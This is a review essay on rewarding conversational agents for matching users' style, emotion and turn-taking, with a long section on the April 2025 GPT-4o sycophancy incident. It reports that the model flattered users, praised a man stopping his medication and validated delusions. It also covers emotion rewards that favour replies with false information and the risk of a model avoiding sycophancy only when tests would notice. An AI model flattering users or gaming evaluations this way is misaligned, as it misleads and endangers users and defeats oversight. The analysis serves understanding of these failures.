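reward = 1 / (0.6/A + 0.4/L)

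The term A falls as a speech recogniser gets more characters wrong, and the term L rises with the average likelihood of the output. A low value of either reduces the reward sharply, but neither measures pitch or phrasing.

The researchers also tried two alternatives. One added a score for how closely the synthesised voice matched the intended speaker's voice, not the user's. The other trained the starting model on human preferences instead of an automatic reward, using 200 preferences in each of three rounds. Twenty-seven people compared pairs of recordings for natural pitch and flow, and their 596 votes produced Elo ratings like those in chess.

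| Version | Character errors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Rewarded for intelligibility | 2.20% | 754 |
| Also rewarded for speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The intelligibility reward made the speech easier to transcribe, but its pitch varied less, and the trained model came last of the nine systems that people rated. It scored 396 points below the starting model, so listeners would be expected to choose the starting model about 91% of the time. Adding speaker similarity to the reward made training unstable, and the model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

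Using human preferences avoided the collapse, but only the second round produced a model rated higher than the starting model. Its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, which could easily be chance with so few votes.

This result suggests another reason why Arora and colleagues' combined training worsened the emotion score. The largest share of their pairs, 61,000 of 165,700, were for intelligibility, and training on these may have flattened the voice.

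*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) reports that pushing a style reward too far often makes the words less accurate, while rewarding only the words usually produces flat speech. To avoid rewarding "expressive gibberish", it sets the whole reward to zero when too many characters are wrong.

A reward for sounding like skilled human speakers can produce speech that listeners dislike. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model learned from experts who spoke slowly to older people. It exaggerated their slowness and added too many pauses, and older listeners gave it some of the lowest ratings. The researchers reduced the problem by changing how they trained the reward model.

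Developers could catch both flat and exaggerated speech by comparing an agent's speech with the normal human range. *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Hallur, Thebaud et al., 2026) calculated such ranges from more than 4,000 hours of conversation. Agitated people vary their pitch more than calm people do, so a single range for everyone flagged the pitch variation of 21% of calm human speakers as abnormal, when it should have flagged about 10%. A separate range for calm speakers reduced this to 10.2%. The check can show whether a calm agent sounds like a calm person, but it doesn't test whether a calm tone suits the conversation.

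### When to start, stop and give way

Timing matters as much as tone to an angry caller, who is likely to interrupt. Some recent speech models can listen while they speak, so they can react before either side has finished. In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to decide every 0.08 seconds whether to speak, continue, stop or stay silent. They took the user's side from recorded conversations between two people and judged the model's timing against the other person's.

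The main part of the reward concerns when the model starts a turn:

start reward = e^(−τ² / 2σ²)

Here τ is the number of seconds between the model's start and the real person's, and σ sets the tolerance, which is smaller for early starts than for late ones. If σ is 0.5 for late starts, a reply that begins half a second late gets 0.61 and one that begins a second late gets 0.14.

A second part rewards brief responses such as "mm-hm" near the moments when the real listener made one. Another subtracts up to 1 when the model keeps talking after the user interrupts. Other penalties cover faults such as missing a turn or speaking without reason.

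Li and colleagues applied the reward only to short sections of the conversations, from one second before the real person began speaking to two seconds after they finished. In each section, the model produced four continuations, and GRPO reinforced the better ones. They compared the trained model with one that had not trained on these conversations and one that had only learned to imitate them. The last three rows come from a separate test in which users hesitate and start speaking again.

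| Measure | No training on the conversations | Imitation | Timing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in starting time, telephone calls | 0.98 s | 1.14 s | 0.69 s |
| Average error in starting time, face-to-face conversations | 1.22 s | 1.34 s | 1.03 s |
| Delay before answering | 7.33 s | 14.24 s | 0.24 s |
| Starts that interrupted the user | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Gave way before the user resumed | 64.8% | 93.3% | 100% |

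Imitating the conversations made the starting times less accurate, while the reward improved them. The rewarded model also did slightly better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

It is less clear that users would prefer the rewarded model. Gemini 3.0 Pro, acting as judge, chose it over the untrained model in 20 of 26 telephone conversations. But Gemini worked from transcripts, times and summary statistics, including the amount of overlap and the typical pause, which the reward had directly affected. Li and colleagues describe the result as better user experience, although no people rated the conversations.

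This reward combines two of the aims. The starting times come from a human reply, and the penalty for talking over an interruption is a rule about what suits the moment. Neither makes the model copy its user. An agent that matched the angry caller's timing would interrupt too, but an agent trained with this reward loses reward unless it gives way when interrupted.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of one recorded person is an imperfect standard, because good timing varies between speakers and languages. A user who speaks slowly and hesitates often may want longer pauses than the recorded person left. The reward also does not depend on what the model says, so "Okay" and a full answer receive the same reward if they begin at the same moment.

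Another weakness is that the recorded user can't react to the model. If the model interrupts, the user carries on as in the original conversation. *CharDuplex* (2026) avoids this by training a speech model with a simulated user who responds to each reply as it unfolds.

### The user's next emotion

A simulated user also makes it possible to reward the effect that a reply has. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, did this with a text system that helps people with tasks such as booking hotels. The system generates several replies to the same message, and the simulator predicts the user's next emotion after each. A positive emotion scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. The reward is then

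(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four replies score 1, 0, 0 and −1, their rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. When all the replies lead to the same score, the program discards them because it can't tell which was better.

This comes closer to rewarding what is right for the moment than any comparison with a recording does. An agent can earn the full reward by calming the angry caller, whatever style it uses. But the caller might also calm down on hearing that a refund is on its way when the agent hasn't arranged one. Feng and colleagues tested the emotion reward alone, a reward for completing the task alone, and the two together, with 3,000 simulated conversations for each system:

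| System | Tasks completed | User's average emotion (−1 to 1) | Errors in stating facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion training | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Trained on emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Labels and emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Labels and task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The emotion reward alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues explain that a reply can improve the simulated user's emotion even when its information is false or incomplete. The emotion reward does not always reduce task completion, however. With a different language model, adding it to the system trained on emotion labels raised completion from 47.5% to 49.8%. Combining the rewards gave the most completed tasks with both models.

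Real users also tried two of the systems. They rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 out of 5 for the system trained with both rewards and 4.05 for the one with no emotion training. They said they got everything they needed in 90.9% of conversations with the first system and 87.8% with the second, but with fewer than 100 ratings of each, this difference could be due to chance. The clearest difference was in how often the systems asked clarifying questions, which appeared in 72.7% of conversations with the fully trained system and 53.1% with the other.

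## How far language models match their users without a matching reward

A reward for more matching is useful only if a model matches too little without one, as Kawano's small chatbot did. Blevins and colleagues measured how closely much larger language models match a partner without such a reward.

### Sixteen models in other people's conversations

Blevins and colleagues tested models from two families that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). They tested each model in a pretrained version, which has only learned to predict the next word of a text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests and answer users.

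Each model took over one speaker's part in existing conversations: 707 everyday dialogues written by learners of English, 1,000 conversations from films and 1,000 interviews from the American radio network NPR. The model received the first five turns, wrote the sixth, and then wrote all that speaker's later turns. The other speaker's lines stayed as they were. Blevins and colleagues compared each reply with the turn just before it in four ways:

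- **Length.** They applied the LSM formula to the number of words in each turn. A ten-word reply to a fifteen-word turn scores 1 − 5/25, or 0.8.
- **Function words.** This is the ordinary LSM score.
- **Names.** They calculated the overlap in proper nouns between the two turns.
- **Word reuse.** This is the share of the different words in the reply that also occur in the previous turn.

They also scored the human reply and a random line the same way. The table shows in how many of the 48 settings (16 models on each of three collections) the model matched significantly more than the human reply did, and in how many it matched significantly more than the random line did.

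| Measure | More than a random line | More than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 of 48 (81%) | 30 of 48 (62.5%) |
| Word reuse | 41 of 48 (85%) | 38 of 48 (79.2%) |
| Names | 48 of 48 (100%) | 17 of 48 (35.4%) |
| Function words | 44 of 48 (92%) | 5 to 27 of 48, depending on the class |

Over-convergence was common in length and word reuse, but less common in names and most function words. This is based on the number of statistically significant differences, regardless of their size. Most settings had about 2,000 replies or more, enough to make even a small difference significant.

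Instruction-tuned models generally matched less than pretrained ones did, especially in the Gemma family, and this often brought them closer to the human baseline. Blevins and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning encourages models to introduce new information. However, instruction-tuned models repeated significantly more names than people did. Larger models matched slightly less than smaller ones on most measures, but the differences were not significant.

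Some of the apparent over-convergence in function words came from the models leaving words out. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The human reply was "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?", while the largest pretrained Llama wrote "Do you want them delivered?" The customer had used no quantifier, so the model scores 1 for that class and the person, who said "some", scores 0. This model underused quantifiers at similar rates whether or not the previous turn contained one (28.6% and 24.1%), so it was probably not adapting to its partner. By contrast, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma used conjunctions so often that it appeared to match less than people did.

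In the radio interviews, models often matched the other speaker's words and names less than people did, but matched length more. An interviewer's short question usually gets a long answer, so an answer of similar length is unusual. Blevins and colleagues also limited replies to 40 tokens (words or parts of words). The average turn in these interviews was 48 words, so the results for length partly reflect that limit.

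### Learning to continue a text

People match each other's style partly because they want approval or want to be understood. Blevins and colleagues argue that language models instead match because they learned to predict text from complete documents, often by a single author. The style of such a document stays fairly constant, so the best prediction usually resembles the earlier text. If a story has used "sofa" five times, the next mention is more likely to be "sofa" than "couch".

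One of their results fits this explanation well. On most measures, a model's first reply was more like the earlier turns of the speaker it had replaced than like the partner's turns. Human speakers also resembled themselves more than their partners. We would expect a model to show this pattern if it continued each part of a script consistently, but not if it copied whoever it was talking to.

The experiment did not test the explanation directly, however, and the prompt's instruction to "continue this conversation" may itself have encouraged consistency. The conversations also differed from most exchanges with an assistant because they were scripted or edited, and the partner's next line never responded to what the model had written.

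### Grammar and longer replies

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) analysed the grammar of the same models' replies in the everyday dialogues. A program broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase consisting of an article and a noun. Eberstadt checked which rules from the previous turn reappeared in the reply. All sixteen models reused more rules from the previous turn than from a turn in an unrelated conversation.

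Every instruction-tuned model also reused more rules than the human speaker did, compared with only four of the eight pretrained models. The instruction-tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to overlap with any turn. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, the order reversed, consistent with the finding that instruction tuning reduces matching. The pretrained models' odds of reusing a rule were then about 2 to 2.5 times the human odds. The instruction-tuned models' odds were at most 1.7 times the human odds, and three of the Gemma models did not differ detectably from people.

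A developer who rewarded total overlap in grammar could therefore get longer and more complex replies instead of closer attention to the user's grammar.

Eberstadt also raises the possibility that training on human preferences rewards similarity indirectly, because people tend to favour others who seem like themselves. If so, some of these models were already trained with a weak, unintended matching reward. The results can't show whether this happened, but the pretrained models matched without any preference training.

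Matching also occurs when models talk to each other. In a 2025 study described by Blevins and colleagues, Florian Kandra, Vera Demberg and Alexander Koller found that two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o converged in their grammar during conversation. Their measure was symmetrical, so it does not show how much each agent adapted to the other.

Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, had language models write both sides of telephone calls between strangers and compared them with real calls from Switchboard. They scored neighbouring turns for similarity near the start of the main conversation and again slightly later:

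| Calls | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of grammar | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.57, then 0.55 | 0.16, then 0.14 | 14 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.80, then 0.83 | 0.28, then 0.33 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first prompt | 0.83, then 0.85 | 0.36, then 0.40 | 84 |
| Vicuna (a smaller model) | 0.57, then 0.55 | 0.14, then 0.15 | 17 |

GPT-4 and Claude matched more than people did from the start, and their matching then increased, while people's did not. The models' much longer turns may explain part of the difference, as in Eberstadt's analysis. Vicuna's scores were close to the human ones, perhaps because it wrote each call in one go instead of turn by turn. Mayor and colleagues suggest that the larger models' exaggerated preference for agreement may explain the rise in matching. GPT-4 began 24% of its turns with "absolutely" when given the basic prompt.

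### Conversations with ChatGPT users

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real users' conversations with ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection that people agreed to share. Blevins used the coordination measure, which scores the model and the user separately. For comparison, Blevins included the learners' dialogues and online chats in which people helped each other with Ubuntu, an operating system.

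| Who matches whom (English) | Function words, average | Negations | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT matching users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users matching ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| People giving Ubuntu help | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT matched its users about twice as much as they matched it in function words, and three times as much in nouns. Its noun score of 0.442 means that ChatGPT was on average 44 percentage points more likely to use a given noun when the user's message contained it than in its replies overall. ChatGPT matched its users more than they matched it in all eight languages that Blevins examined, including Portuguese and Chinese.

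Some of the difference in noun matching comes from the kind of conversation, since someone who asks how to sort a list needs an answer about lists. People giving Ubuntu help also answered questions and matched nouns far less, but they wrote much shorter messages. The English ChatGPT conversations contained about ten times as many tokens as the same number of Ubuntu conversations, so ChatGPT had many more chances to use any particular noun.

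Blevins found no consistent change in matching during a conversation. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, used a different measure on 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o from the same collection. The model's adaptation was strong in its first reply and then levelled off, while users' use of personal pronouns gradually moved towards the model's.

Other studies have found that models match people's meaning more closely than their style. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, in *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, compared models' and people's answers to the same kinds of question, and found that models' answers were closer to the question in meaning but less close in style. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference paper on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that meaning converged in about 77% of them, while language diverged in about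 57%.

These results can be consistent with Blevins's because coordination measures how much a speaker's style changes in response to the other speaker's, not how similar the two styles are. A model that always answers a user's short, casual fragments in formal paragraphs will still have a high coordination score if it uses more negations whenever the user does.

### A naming game with GPT-5

Like the older dialogue systems that Shi and colleagues tested, a newer model can fail to adopt the terms its partner chose. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested GPT-5 with live partners. The players took turns describing ambiguous figures made of geometric shapes so their partner could pick the right one from a grid. Each of the ten figures came up five times.

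Pairs of people soon agreed on short names for the figures, such as "the ice skater". Their messages shrank from 20 words to 6, and their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Pairs of one person and GPT-5 started at 54% accuracy and reached only about 70%. The overlap between successive descriptions of the same figure started at about 0.23 for both kinds of pair. By the last round it had risen to 0.43 for two people but only 0.30 for a person and GPT-5. People often proposed a name that the model did not use, as it tended to describe the shapes instead.

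People describing a figure to another person kept more of the previous wording if it had worked. GPT-5 showed no significant tendency to do this with human partners. When Jones and colleagues prompted the model to use analogies and shorten its descriptions over time, it kept successful wording more often and its messages were as short as people's. Accuracy and overlap were still lower than in human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 99% accuracy together with the original prompt, which suggests that the model did worse with human partners because they interpreted the figures differently.

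Results were worse in a similar game with pictures of baskets, reported in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026). When a person described the baskets to an AI, the two used few of the same words, and their accuracy fell over the rounds.

### Whether people match machines

Before language models became common, people often matched computers more than they matched each other. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, attribute this mainly to the wish to be understood. If a computer calls a vehicle a "coach", a user may say "coach" too, in case it doesn't know the word "bus". Priming alone would make people match computers and each other equally, and a wish to be liked would give them no reason to match computers more.

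In five experiments, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues told people that a scripted partner was either a person or a computer (*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*). People reused the partner's words more when they thought it was a computer, and more still when a start-up screen presented the computer as basic rather than advanced, although the partner behaved identically in every case. Wu and Cai (2026) review this and related work in *A model of rational interlocutors*.

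Believing that a partner is a computer does not always change how much people match it. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* reports speech experiments in which people matched computers and humans equally in grammar and word choice. A robotic voice made the partner seem less competent but did not change how much people matched it. Wu and Cai also describe three experiments in which people copied a partner's unnecessary detail to the same degree whether they thought the partner was a computer or a person. An example of such detail is saying "the blue square" when there is only one square. Priming explains these results more easily than beliefs about the partner do.

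Wu and Cai expect people's tendency to match computers more than they match each other to weaken, now that few people think language models use language poorly. The WildChat results support this, since users matched ChatGPT about as much as people match each other. In a 2025 study that Wu and Cai cite, people matched the grammar of the same human partner less when they believed the partner was artificial.

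Beliefs can't explain all of the change. In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) had 20 people play a game in which two partners each write a word at the same time and try to arrive at the same one. Successful games took 6.4 rounds on average with another person and 8.4 with GPT-4o. People chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when playing with the model, and being told that the partner was a person or an AI made no significant difference. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed the model adapting to their words and did not adapt to its words in return. If so, a model that converges too much can make its user match it less.

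Language learners may behave differently. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* found that learners reused an AI partner's grammar more than a human partner's in live speech, even after allowing for how much the AI said. Learners may match the AI because they treat it as an example of correct language, a reason most users don't have.

### Rewarding a model that already matches

If a model already matches its users more than people match each other, as ChatGPT did with nouns, a reward that rises with matching pushes it further from the human level. A reward for reaching the human level, like Kawano's, would reduce its matching instead. Listeners may not like the human level best, however. Kanezaki and colleagues' raters preferred the closest match, but they judged single replies from a Twitter chatbot.

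A single target for all kinds of matching would also be a mistake. The same assistant might need to repeat fewer of a user's ordinary nouns, keep its function words as they are, and adopt more of the user's chosen names for things. Developers should therefore measure each kind of matching in the untrained model before deciding what to reward.

The user's style may not be a good target. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), people's messages to human assistants scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, and 5.3% higher for grammatical fluency, than their messages to a language model. People may write curtly to a model to save effort, without wanting curt answers. An agent rewarded for matching these messages would become less polite and less grammatical.

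Matching is also weaker evidence of attention in a model than in a person. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker argued that people match each other's style when they are closely engaged, but a model can match just by continuing the style of the text. The instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama, one of the smallest models in Eberstadt's comparison, reused the largest share of its partner's grammar. Its high score is no reason to think it understood its partner better than the 70-billion-parameter version did. Users may still take matching as a sign of understanding, and Blevins and colleagues warn that human-like matching could lead people to trust a model that is unreliable for the task.

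## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: an instruction to match tone and a reward from user approval

For at least a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had an instruction to match its users' tone. In late April, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, partly by adding a reward based on users' approval, and the chatbot began praising almost anything people told it. Some observers blamed the instruction, while OpenAI mainly blamed the training. Both are simpler ways to make a chatbot pleasant to talk to than rewarding it for matching its users' style, and either could make it go along with users too readily. But neither involved a score for matching, so the incident is not an example of such a reward going wrong.

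### What users saw

OpenAI gives the fullest account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's instructions as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

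OpenAI had expected users to notice little. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April mentions memory, science problems and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users soon posted examples of obvious flattery. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a Reddit user who proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust. When a man wrote that he was going to stop taking his medication, the answer began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025).

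More ordinary requests had similar results. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on an outline and being told that the material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the praise at first, then began to wonder whether the chatbot would ever point out a second-rate idea.

People share screenshots because they are striking, so these examples don't show how often the model behaved this way. But OpenAI acknowledged the problem and called it sycophancy, which here means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty. It said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Hoegen and colleagues had warned of something similar in a voice agent that copies an angry user's manner.

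### The reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI trains its chat models in two stages after they have learned to predict text. The models first learn to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning to reward them for several things, such as being correct and safe, following the company's rules and pleasing users. The balance between these rewards shapes how the models behave.

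The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

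A made-up example shows how giving user approval more weight could favor flattery. A user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights or explain how it turned users' votes into a reward. It probably trained a model to predict the votes, because a newly written reply has none yet.

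OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading that an idea is brilliant, but someone who invests $30,000 in it will learn only much later whether the advice was good.

ChatGPT's users also rate answers to their own messages. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. A stranger reading the plan for the gag gift has no personal reason to want it called genius. Kanezaki and colleagues' raters were also strangers, judging replies to messages they had not written.

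It is not entirely clear how new this use of votes was. In its first post, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of teaching its models, but in its second, it presents the votes as an additional reward signal in this update. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a note also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used them this way before. The company may previously have used votes less directly. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

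### Why the tests missed it

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, rather than danger to users who meant no harm, such as the man who wanted to stop his medication.

The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Because training had rewarded the model for earning approval, it was likely to do well on these measures whether or not its answers had improved. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' combined score for chatbots had a similar weakness.

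Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its change of tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had separate research on mirroring users and on emotional reliance, but neither line of research was part of the release process. The company chose the favourable numbers over its testers' impressions and released the update.

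OpenAI said afterwards that this was the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to consider blocking a release over personality problems, and to let volunteers try some models earlier. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users later regret, but users may stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that agrees with them.

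### The instruction to match tone

On Sunday night, OpenAI made a quick fix by changing the system prompt, the text that a company places in front of every conversation. OpenAI did not publish the old or new version, but a hacker called Pliny the Liberator had extracted both. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows them side by side. In the old version, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's "tone and preference" and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." In the new version, OpenAI asked the model to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

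*ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (CL4R1T4S, 2025), part of an unofficial collection of leaked prompts, contains longer text for the two versions. OpenAI replaced the lines on matching tone, natural conversation and curiosity with lines on honesty, directness and professionalism. The other instructions, on follow-up questions and diagrams, hardly changed.

At first, the company seemed to blame the old prompt. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the system message at launch had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an antidote. Willison later wrote in a correction that OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary measure while the company withdrew the model. OpenAI's post of 2 May doesn't mention the line.

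The dates support the correction, because an instruction that was already in place can't by itself explain a sudden change. The same instruction appears in *gpt4o tasks and automation 03272025* (2025), a leaked GPT-4o prompt from 27 March, four weeks before the update. *ChatGPT o3 o4 mini 04 16 2025* (elder-plinius, 2025) records nearly the same wording in the prompt for two other OpenAI models.

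The instruction may still have contributed to the sycophancy. Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the "last few" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. A milder form of the problem may therefore have existed while the instruction was in force. The same instruction could also have had a stronger effect on the updated model. The word "preference" might mean a liking for short answers, but a model trained to win approval might treat it as a liking for good news.

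An instruction to match only the user's tone could still affect the content of a reply. If a user writes "I've finally stopped taking my pills!!!", an equally excited answer will sound like congratulations, even if a warning follows. This mechanism is plausible, but the example does not show that it operated in April 2025.

We can't learn much from the effect of the new prompt either, because OpenAI removed the request to match and added a warning against flattery at the same time. Any improvement could have come from either change. To separate their effects, the company would have to run the updated model with three prompts: the old one, the old one without the matching lines, and the old one with the warning added. Neither of its posts reports such a test.

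Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit after the withdrawal. According to VentureBeat's summary, Jang considered system prompts too blunt to reliably produce behaviour as delicate as graceful disagreement. If so, deleting one line would probably not have fixed the problem. The line may still have contributed to it, and OpenAI clearly expected a prompt change to have some effect, since it used one to limit the damage.

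### What OpenAI allows a model to adapt

OpenAI already had a rule against this behaviour. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should act, included a section called "Don't be sycophantic" in the version of 11 April, two weeks before the update. Under this rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge a user's opinion or empathise with their reasons for it, but should not change its own position "solely to agree". When users ask for criticism, it should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than a "sponge that doles out praise".

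Three of the document's examples show where OpenAI draws the line between manner and content:

| Situation | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A user shares an accurate definition and calls it "kind of bad" | Say that it is accurate and short, and suggest what a fuller one might add | Agree that it is lacking, without constructive suggestions |
| A user shares a haiku that doesn't follow the 5-7-5 pattern | Praise it, suggest an improvement and mention the pattern | Praise it without mentioning the pattern |
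| A user has cheated on a girlfriend and asks if she will forgive him | Express sympathy and offer to talk about rebuilding trust | Tell him that he is sure to be forgiven if he is truly sorry |

In the haiku example, the acceptable answer contains more praise than the unacceptable one. The unacceptable answer fails because of what it omits, so a program that detected sycophancy by counting compliments would choose the wrong reply. Testing for style matching would not help either, since both answers are warm and neither imitates the user's clipped style.

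In the document, the rule against sycophancy has the same rank as the rule against lying. Developers and users can override rules of this rank explicitly but not implicitly, so a user can presumably get a cheerful pep talk by asking for one, but sounding cheerful doesn't count as asking the model to hide bad news.

GPT-4o broke the rule while the rule was in force. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman it was concerning that the company had released a model with goals so clearly different from the ones it wanted. A written rule affects a model only as far as training or instructions enforce it, and here another reward outweighed it.

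OpenAI has since revised the document several times. According to its release notes, the October 2025 version covers users with delusions or mania, and a model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. The version of 18 August 2026 clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises. In the medication example, a model can likewise recognise that someone feels better without pills and still say that stopping suddenly may be dangerous.

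OpenAI was still working on tone adaptation in January 2026, when it changed the system prompt of a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. The context includes more than the user's tone and may call for a different one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month.

### Letting the user choose the style

ChatGPT's users can also select a style by choosing a personality, such as Friendly, Candid, Efficient or Cynical, so ChatGPT doesn't have to infer the style from how they write. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* explains that the choice affects how ChatGPT communicates but not what it can do or which safety rules it follows.

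The sample answers mostly fit that description. In one example, a user is worried because a friend read their message an hour ago and has not replied. The Efficient answer is that an hour's silence is not unusual. The Quirky answer compares the user's imagination to a Greek chorus, but also concludes that the silence means roughly nothing.

Other samples show how hard it is to change only the style. When asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the default personality begins "Technically… maybe", while the Candid one begins "not really". OpenAI also promises that the Candid personality will clearly point out risks and gaps. If another personality leaves out a flaw that Candid would mention, the user's choice of style has changed the content of the advice. The gentler reply could then count as sycophantic by the standard of the haiku example.

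### Measuring sycophancy since the incident

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to measure sycophancy separately from tone. *Quoting Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's description of an automatic classifier for conversations in which people ask Claude for personal guidance. Among other things, the classifier checks whether Claude is willing to push back, keeps its position when challenged and gives praise in proportion to merit. A reply can meet these criteria whether it is written in slang or formal prose.

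A model should still change its answer when a user points out a real mistake. OpenAI's rule allows this, since it forbids only changes made "solely to agree", but a classifier then has to judge whether the user's argument was good, which is much harder than detecting a change of position.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published by OpenAI in March 2026, describes a broader test that gave several models 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the *Model Spec*. GPT-5 Thinking scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as following the rules. By this measure, GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of cases, GPT-5.3 Instant in 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

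These figures suggest a general improvement, but they don't show that sycophancy fell, because they cover behavior from following instructions to handling sensitive topics, with no separate result for sycophancy. Each part of the document has fewer than three test conversations on average. Guo and Wolfe also caution that the older models were trained before the latest rules existed, so some of the increase was to be expected.

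The test also uses simple, everyday conversations, with no attempt to trick the model. Adler warned that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious". Such a model would probably do well on simple cases like the haiku, where the missing fact is easy to check, but could still flatter a user about a business plan that nobody else had read.

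## Does matching tone lead to echoing views? Experiments on warmth, validation and personal context

The GPT-4o incident can't show whether matching users' tone affected what the model agreed with, because OpenAI was also rewarding the model for users' approval. An experiment can test this by changing only a model's style. The change might make the model affirm things it would otherwise dispute. It might also leave the answer unchanged but make users more likely to believe it.

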